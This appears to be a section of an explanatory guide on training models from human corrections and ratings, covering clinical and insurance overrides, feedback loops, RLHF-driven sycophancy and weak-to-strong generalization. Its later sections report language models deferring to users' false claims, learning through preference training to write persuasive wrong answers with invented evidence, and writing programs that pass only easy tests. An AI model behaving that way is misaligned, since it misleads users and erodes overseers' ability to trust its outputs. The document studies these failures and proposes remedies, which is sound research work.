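| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
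| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

After training, the models' summaries were more like doctors' summaries, but the notes supported less of their content. A hospital that checked only how well the summaries matched its doctors' would have judged the training a success.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 classify every edit and reversed the unsupported ones before training. Models trained on these filtered edits still generally matched the doctors' summaries better than the original models did. They lost little or no accuracy, even though they wrote longer summaries and so had more chances to make mistakes. Qwen's average summary, for instance, grew from 109 words to 220.

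A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect a doctor's personal taste. With this filter, Qwen and Llama wrote their best-supported summaries, but their match with the doctors' summaries improved less. Some of the "personal" edits may have been useful, or GPT-5.5 may have misclassified them, since it agreed with nurse practitioners on only 52% of the edits they checked for personal taste.

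Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients without knowing which model had written them. For eight patients, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained without the unsupported edits, they found its summary at least as well supported as the original's for nine patients. With the stricter filter, that was true for six, but ten patients are too few to show that it did harm.

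The study's main weakness is that the edits were simulated. GPT-5.5 both made and filtered them, though the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. Some facts may also have looked unsupported only because the database lacked the relevant notes. The study treated the doctors' summaries as correct, so it shows the value of removing unsupported edits but can't show what happens when the doctors are wrong.

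A similar problem arose in choosing studies for medical reviews. *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Bio-SIEVE, whose decisions got worse when its developers trained it to give reasons for excluding studies as well. The developers blamed this partly on reasons that reviewers had based on full articles, when the model could see only the abstracts.

### Why acceptance doesn't prove an answer right

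An organization might instead train its model on the recommendations that reviewers accepted. But the insurer's audit found errors in 4% of accepted recommendations, or about 360 a quarter. Training on those errors would reinforce the mistakes that reviewers already miss.

Reviewers can miss errors even when the right answer is in front of them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 in some cases and a 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and the rest that an AI had.

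When the suggested grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave grades about 1.6 points from the fair one on average, compared with 1.4 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that this error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

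For training a model on such grades, the error that remained under both labels matters more than the difference between them. A model that marks good work three points too low would improve by training on the teachers' grades, but the training would also reinforce some of its harshness. Teachers would probably miss more errors without a list of right and wrong answers.

People who check an AI's suggested labels are in a similar position. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) warns that seeing the suggestions changes how people process information and can introduce systematic errors into the data. The insurer would get better training data from the one claim in 20 that reviewers decide before seeing the recommendation. Those decisions can still be wrong, but the model hasn't influenced them.

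### Models that change their own training data

Training on real outcomes avoids relying on reviewers' opinions, but the outcomes may depend on what the model recommended. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when clinicians act on an imperfect model's predictions, they change how often the predicted outcome appears in future data.

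Suppose that without urgent treatment, 40% of patients with certain symptoms would die. A model predicts this correctly, doctors treat the patients urgently, and only 10% die. If the hospital retrains the model on these records but leaves out the treatment, the model will learn that the symptoms carry a 10% risk of death. Doctors who trust the new prediction will treat fewer such patients urgently, and more will die.

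The University of Michigan page *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a Mount Sinai study that found retraining can make a model worse. The damage can also spread to other models. If a sepsis model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents some deaths, so a hospital that later builds a model to predict death will train it on data that the sepsis model has already changed.

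Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a self-fulfilling feedback loop. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die and doctors respond with less aggressive treatment, the patient becomes more likely to die. The records then seem to confirm the prediction, and retraining on them makes the model more confident.

Even a good override can produce misleading training data. If a doctor overrides a low-risk rating and prevents a death, the patient's survival makes the rating look correct. Training on that outcome will reinforce the error, and the next doctor will have to catch the same mistake.

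Lenders also have no repayment records for the applicants they refuse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can mislead a model. Its remedy is to set a plausible range for how likely refused applicants were to repay, then train a model that does as well as possible in the worst case within that range. In a lending experiment, this performed about as well as retraining on every applicant's repayment outcome. The method depends on the range being right, though data from earlier approvals can help narrow it.

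Feedback doesn't always ruin retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that repeated retraining can find causes of the outcome that don't depend on the model, even if they are weak compared with the model's own influence. In the hospital example, suppose doctors respond to each point of predicted risk with enough extra treatment to lower the death rate by 0.75 points:

death rate = 40% − 0.75 × predicted risk

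A prediction of 40% leads to a death rate of 10%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 10%, so doctors treat less and the death rate rises to 32.5%. The swings shrink each time the hospital retrains the model, and the prediction settles at about 23%. For patients whose untreated risk is 20%, it settles at about 11%, so the model still ranks the two groups correctly.

But a stable prediction can be misleading. The 23% figure is correct for patients who get the treatment that doctors now give. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know that the risk without treatment is 40%. The swings before the prediction stabilizes could also lead to deaths. The hospital should at least include each patient's treatment in the training data. Where safe, it could also keep a small group of recent cases in which nobody saw the model's prediction.

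### When reviewers reject good but difficult advice

People sometimes override a recommendation because they don't feel able to carry it out. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *suppression bias* for when the model then learns to stop making that recommendation.

In one example, an AI recommends that primary-care clinicians start certain heart-failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have little experience with this kind of treatment and refer the patients to a cardiologist instead. A model that gives every clinician's decision equal weight will learn that a referral is better and stop recommending the drug.

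Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the task. If each inexperienced clinician counts as 0.3 and each experienced one as 1, the 15 experienced clinicians who accept the recommendation outweigh the 35 inexperienced ones who reject it, by 15 to 10.5. The weighting would also reduce the influence of inexperienced clinicians who accept almost everything, since their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is good.

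Clinicians' skill is hard to measure. The proposed method, which builds on the preference training of language models, alternates between estimating which recommendations are right and judging clinicians by how well their choices fit those estimates. This can become circular, because clinicians who agree with the model will count as skilled, and their choices will then make the model more certain. Singh and colleagues would therefore reject any model whose preferred actions were associated with worse patient outcomes. Even that check can mislead, since sicker patients may get different treatment. Experienced clinicians may also share a bias, and giving their choices extra weight would amplify it.

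Once a recommendation disappears, the mistake is hard to correct, because nobody can accept or override advice they never see. The override rate may even fall, which looks like progress. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing some low-rated recommendations and comparing the model's recommendations with clinical guidelines to find what it has stopped recommending.

They also argue that the reason for an override should determine what happens next. An override is a useful training example if the clinician had the same facts as the model and disagreed, but not if the clinician had no time to discuss the drug. If a clinic's rules require a cardiologist's approval, the model needs to be given that rule. If clinicians lack experience, the clinic should help them gain it.

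This is a sensible way to sort overrides, but Singh and colleagues have not yet published tests of their method. An override isn't necessarily wrong just because the clinician lacks experience. Someone who has never started a patient on the drug may be right to refer patients elsewhere until help is available. The model should keep recommending the drug, but the clinic shouldn't count every referral as a harmful override.

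### Corrections that improved a system

Agarwal and colleagues got better results by checking the experts' decisions before training on them. Three experts had sorted 5,263 records for a review of research on causes of death, with one expert judging each record. A language model then sorted the same records without seeing the experts' decisions, and the experts rechecked the roughly 40% on which it disagreed. The model was often wrong, but in a separate test it caught 11 of 14 known labeling errors.

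To prepare the training data, an expert reviewed 1,346 disagreements and explained what was wrong with the model's reasoning. The team trained a smaller model on the first model's reasoning, the expert's notes and the verified decisions. On 1,000 test articles, the smaller model found 160 of the 166 relevant studies, compared with 151 for a version trained on the decisions alone. A version trained on the reasoning without the expert's notes also found 160, but it included 325 irrelevant studies, compared with 119 for the version trained with the notes.

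The nine-study advantage over training on decisions alone could be partly luck, because the researchers trained each version only once. The test may also favor models that learned from the first model's reasoning, because the experts rechecked their decisions only where that model disagreed with them.

Another approach is to turn corrections into rules and leave the model unchanged. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when answering questions about 159 records of cancer trials. Many of the questions are about facts that the records imply but don't state, such as what type of drug a trial tested. From corrections on 299 questions, the system wrote and validated 24 short, reusable programs.

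On 1,201 other questions, the system derived 92.6% of individual values correctly, up from 84.6%. To check whether it had simply memorized the corrected answers, the researchers gave it corrections from only half of the trials. Its accuracy on the other half still rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%.

The researchers simulated the corrections using known right answers, so they never tested the system on a harmful override. Even so, its score fell from 100% to 5.9% on 17 questions about a group of cancer drugs called anti-VEGF agents, because it applied a rule it had learned for a similar type of question. The average improvement would not have revealed this drop. A person can at least read a bad rule and delete it, which is much easier than finding and removing what a retrained model has wrongly learned.

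### Turning the insurer's log into training data

The insurer should first verify the answers, which it can do with the blind adjudication from its audit. Disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. In *Deep aerenchyma*, a study of rice roots, two biologists reviewed 23 images on which a model and human annotators differed widely. They attributed 124 errors to the annotators and 112 to the model, and couldn't decide about another 16.

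Next, the insurer should classify each verified answer by asking an assessor to point to the part of the model's inputs that supports it. If the assessor can't, the answer doesn't belong in the training data yet. The reviewer's stated reason is a useful clue but not enough by itself, because the reviewer may be wrong that the model misread the file, or may cite a fact as new when it was already there.

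The insurer can then filter the data. It should keep supported corrections, including those to wrong recommendations that reviewers had accepted. If it can record facts the model lacked, such as plumbers' reports, for future claims, it should add them to the model's inputs. It should also keep examples where a reviewer wrongly overrode the model, with the model's original answer marked as correct. If the training data contain only the model's mistakes, the model may learn to change its answer on similar claims that it was getting right.

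The remaining examples need weights. The assessors scored 400 of 1,000 overridden claims but only 600 of 9,000 accepted ones, so each scored override represents 2.5 claims and each scored acceptance represents 15. Without these weights, the model would train on data in which overrides were far more common than in real work.

If the insurer also wants to use overrides that no assessor has checked, it should weight them by each reviewer's record. For a yes/no decision, an override from someone whose overrides are right 80% of the time is 4-to-1 evidence for the new answer. Three independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time provide only about 3.4-to-1 evidence when they all agree. An override from someone who is right half the time is not evidence for either answer.

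These records should come from adjudicated cases on the same type of claim and be corrected for luck as described in the audit section. Qualifications are a poor substitute for such records. In the grading experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers with postgraduate degrees but had no detectable effect on those with only a bachelor's degree, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

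The last step is to test the new model on claims that no reviewer has handled, scoring it against answers from independent assessors. If the insurer used its reviewers' decisions as the answer key, a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%, even though it would be right on only 90.8% of claims.

The insurer could run the old and new models on 1,000 fresh claims and ask assessors to judge only those on which the models differ. Suppose the models differ on 50 claims, and the new model is right on 35 and the old one on 15. The new model is 2 percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The insurer should also break down the results by type of claim, since an overall gain could hide a failure like the one on anti-VEGF drugs.

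The insurer should examine the 15 claims that only the old model got right. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) warns that people can work less well with an updated model if it makes mistakes where the old one was reliable. It proposes measuring how much of the old model's correct behavior the new one keeps. In its example, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs of patients correctly by risk. The new one ranks 28 correctly, but these include only 25 of the original 26. If the 15 claims are mostly of one kind, the insurer should warn reviewers before switching models or keep using the old model for claims of that kind.

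## Training language models on judgments from people who know less than the model

The home insurer can have an assessor look up what a policy covers, but companies that train general-purpose language models often depend on people who can't be sure which of two answers is right. As models improve, these people more often know less than the model about a question, and training on their judgments can make the model's answers worse.

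Companies usually collect such judgments for *preference training*, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds more likely. If raters tend to choose a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the language model learns to write it.

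### How a small bias grows

Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out, like those in training data made from overrides, but a bias that raters share can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when raters favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, their result reduces to:

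new odds of agreeing = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ

Here *p* is the share of comparisons that the agreeing answer wins, and *k* is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons (*p* = 0.6). Training raises the model's rate of agreement to 27% when *k* is 1, 65% when *k* is 5, and 94% when *k* is 10, which is far above the raters' 60%.

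The same formula predicts that a model will agree less if raters prefer corrections even slightly. To see whether agreement rises or falls in practice, the researchers took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

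### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training fools real people. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups judged work the model produced before and after training, without knowing which was which.

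| Task | Rise in approval | Mistaken ratings, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely improved, but its invented evidence became more believable and its arguments more consistent. Its programs became harder to read, and even wrong ones often passed the few tests raters wrote.

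Training would favor persuasion because persuasive writing can raise approval without making answers more accurate. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, so they approve 65% overall. If more persuasive writing raises approval of wrong answers to 65%, overall approval rises to 77.5%. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 75% of the time.

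The programming result depends on a simulated rater, because the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. The models were tiny by today's standards, and raters with more time would have caught more errors, though a stronger model can make errors that take longer to find.

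### Students that outperformed their teachers

A year earlier, researchers at OpenAI had reported a more hopeful result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human who knows less. They trained the weak model on right answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on right answers to find its ceiling, then calculated:

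share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

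The strong student model had probably already learned most of what it needed, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, though, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors.

These results are compatible with those of Wen, Zhong and colleagues because the two teams studied different steps of training. Burns and colleagues trained students on a fixed set of labels, so nothing a student wrote could influence its teacher's judgment. In preference training, the model keeps writing new answers, and training reinforces whichever ones score well, including those whose mistakes the raters miss. A model can therefore learn to exploit its raters' errors in preference training even if it would avoid copying a teacher's scattered errors when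 trained on fixed labels. Burns and colleagues did not study this reinforcement step, and their weakest result came from the task closest to it, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On that task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Later work has improved on these numbers but has not solved the problem. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

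But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score based on the right answers. Someone who knows less than the model can't provide such a score. Weak-to-strong training works well on some tests, but one of the agents' best methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

### When a user wrongly corrects the model

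People also correct models in conversation. If a user says that a right answer is wrong and the model accepts the correction, the result is a harmful override. Researchers call the model's behavior *sycophancy*, a term that also covers flattery and other kinds of excessive agreement.

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model a question with a known answer, objecting to its reply and asking again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave up 13% to 27.5% of their right answers when users made false claims. Even asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

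Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. So Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation without the objection and subtracted the changes that still occurred. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On moral questions, a user who was fairly confident of the opposite view raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet 5, but had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

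On arithmetic problems, which have a correct answer, the same kind of objection affected two models in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about 70 percentage points more often after the objection, usually without showing new work, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and was much more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. A test that counts only changed answers would classify both behaviors as sycophancy.

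In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often four small open models gave up right answers and fixed wrong ones on multiple-choice questions after an objection that gave no reason. Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. When it had to reply briefly, it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When it had room to reason, it gave up 13.6% and fixed 43.2%, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges broke right answers without repairing wrong ones, so such objections do not reliably improve accuracy.

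The break-even formula for human reviewers also applies here. When Qwen3-4B is allowed to reason, baseless objections make it more accurate only if its initial answers are right less than about 76% of the time (0.432/(0.432 + 0.136)). A model that responded to objections in the same way but was initially right 90% of the time would lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy. Real users may object more often when the model is wrong, which would make their objections more useful.

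### Is preference training to blame?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three small open models were already sycophantic before preference training, the stage many researchers have blamed for sycophancy. They tested the models after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model on example conversations before preference training, and by the end of that earlier stage, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. The formula above shows how preference training could cause sycophancy, but it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

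This doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, and the smaller models may have learned the behavior from them.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even versions with no training on conversations or preferences deferred to a claim in the question. But they rarely dropped an earlier answer because a user objected, whereas every version with later training did so. Yang and colleagues found high rates of dropped answers even in versions without that training. Their test did not measure how often answers changed without an objection, so some of those changes may have been inconsistency.

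Models seem to treat a user's statement as evidence and give it too much weight, so a desire to please the user may not be the main reason they adopt false claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. Models were also more likely to adopt a false claim from an apparently reliable source than from the user.

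### A mentor whose feedback made small models worse

*MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, July 2026), a study of psychotherapy training, shows how the effect of feedback can depend on who receives it. Language models played the patient, the trainee therapist and an expert mentor in 2,100 simulated sessions. After each session, the trainee chose a diagnosis. The mentor then read the transcript, commented on how the trainee had conducted the session and asked a question to prompt reflection. The trainee could then keep or change the diagnosis.

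Feedback made diagnoses more accurate in five of the seven setups. It helped most with borderline personality disorder, where accuracy rose from 65% to 83%, but accuracy on depression fell from 91% to 83%. The two setups that got worse both used the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, which abandoned 12% to 16% of its correct diagnoses. One larger model abandoned 4.8%, and the others almost never abandoned a correct diagnosis.

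Rizzi and colleagues attribute this to small models deferring too readily. But the same small model also played the mentor, so the feedback may have been worse too. A trainee also has more reason to reconsider than a model whose user says an answer is wrong, because the mentor has expert standing, has read the whole session and is supposed to make the trainee think again.

### Rewards that someone can check

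The most direct remedy is to reward a model for being right instead of for pleasing a rater. Developers can do this by running the model's programs against thorough tests or checking its mathematical proofs with software. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, rewarding correctness made the model more accurate and less misleading.

However, the check has to cover what matters. When the same experiment rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, the resulting programs were good at passing easy tests. Checkable rewards also don't teach a model to resist a mistaken user. OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time before its final stage of training on checkable rewards and 93.5% of the time afterward.

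Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose penalizing a model when it agrees with a false belief, and prove that a penalty of the right size is the smallest change that stops training from increasing such agreement. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know that the belief is false, so the method is best suited to questions that someone has already settled.

### Helping raters and combining them

An AI critic could point out errors that raters miss. This works best when the rater can check the criticism, as the doctor could check the patient's temperature in the diagnosis trial. A critic that is merely persuasive may mislead raters in the same way as the original answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

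Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques for its weak teacher. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on chat preferences. This is a reason for caution about AI-assisted rating, but it doesn't settle whether it works, because the teacher was a very small model and people might make better use of critiques.

Using several raters helps if their mistakes differ. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports text-classification tests with three weak teachers on unfamiliar kinds of data. Simply combining the three recovered 7% of the gap for one pair of models and 29% for another, no better than using one teacher. RAVEN, a method that learns how much weight to give each teacher, recovered 75% and 86%. The gaps were only about four percentage points, so RAVEN's gain in accuracy was three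 to four points.

Weighting can't correct an error that every rater makes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which quality checks based on agreement will miss. If a company rushes all its raters, for instance, they may all favor answers that look right at a glance.

### Holding a position without becoming stubborn

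Developers could also train models to defend right answers, but a model that never changes its answer can't learn from a user who is right. In tests where half the suggested answers were right, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less likely to accept good information.

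Lee got a similar result by changing a model's internal activity directly. At one setting, Qwen3-4B no longer abandoned any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it fixed fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling it not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Both tests gave the model little or no room to reason.

A better goal is for the model, when corrected, to redo the work, say how sure it is and explain what would change its mind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already redid the work on many arithmetic problems. Stating its confidence would help only if the model also acted on that confidence. Even when allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least a 90% probability.

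Showing its work can make a model more likely to keep its answer, even when the answer is wrong. When Huang and Zhang put a correct step-by-step calculation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, objections raised the rate at which it gave up that answer by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points without the calculation. An incorrect calculation made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer when a user disputed it. Developers should therefore reward a model for checking its earlier steps, and test it with both right and wrong objections.

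### Where nobody can check

Some questions have no test, proof or later outcome to settle them. Examples include whether moral advice is wise, whether a research plan is the best available, and whether a long analysis has left out something important. If experts know less than the model, their agreement on such a question doesn't show that they are right, so nobody can tell whether a rater's correction improved the output or made it worse.

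A developer can still limit the damage by training less hard on ratings it can't check. In the example at the start of this section, light training raised the model's agreement with mistaken users from 20% to 27%, while heavy training raised it to 94%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that a strong model should avoid training too long on a weak teacher's labels.

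The developer can also mix in questions whose answers it knows but its raters don't. If approval rises on those questions while accuracy stays flat, the model is probably becoming more persuasive, and the developer should stop training on those ratings. If accuracy rises too, that is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable, because raters who can spot errors in answers to short, settled questions may still miss them in a long research plan.
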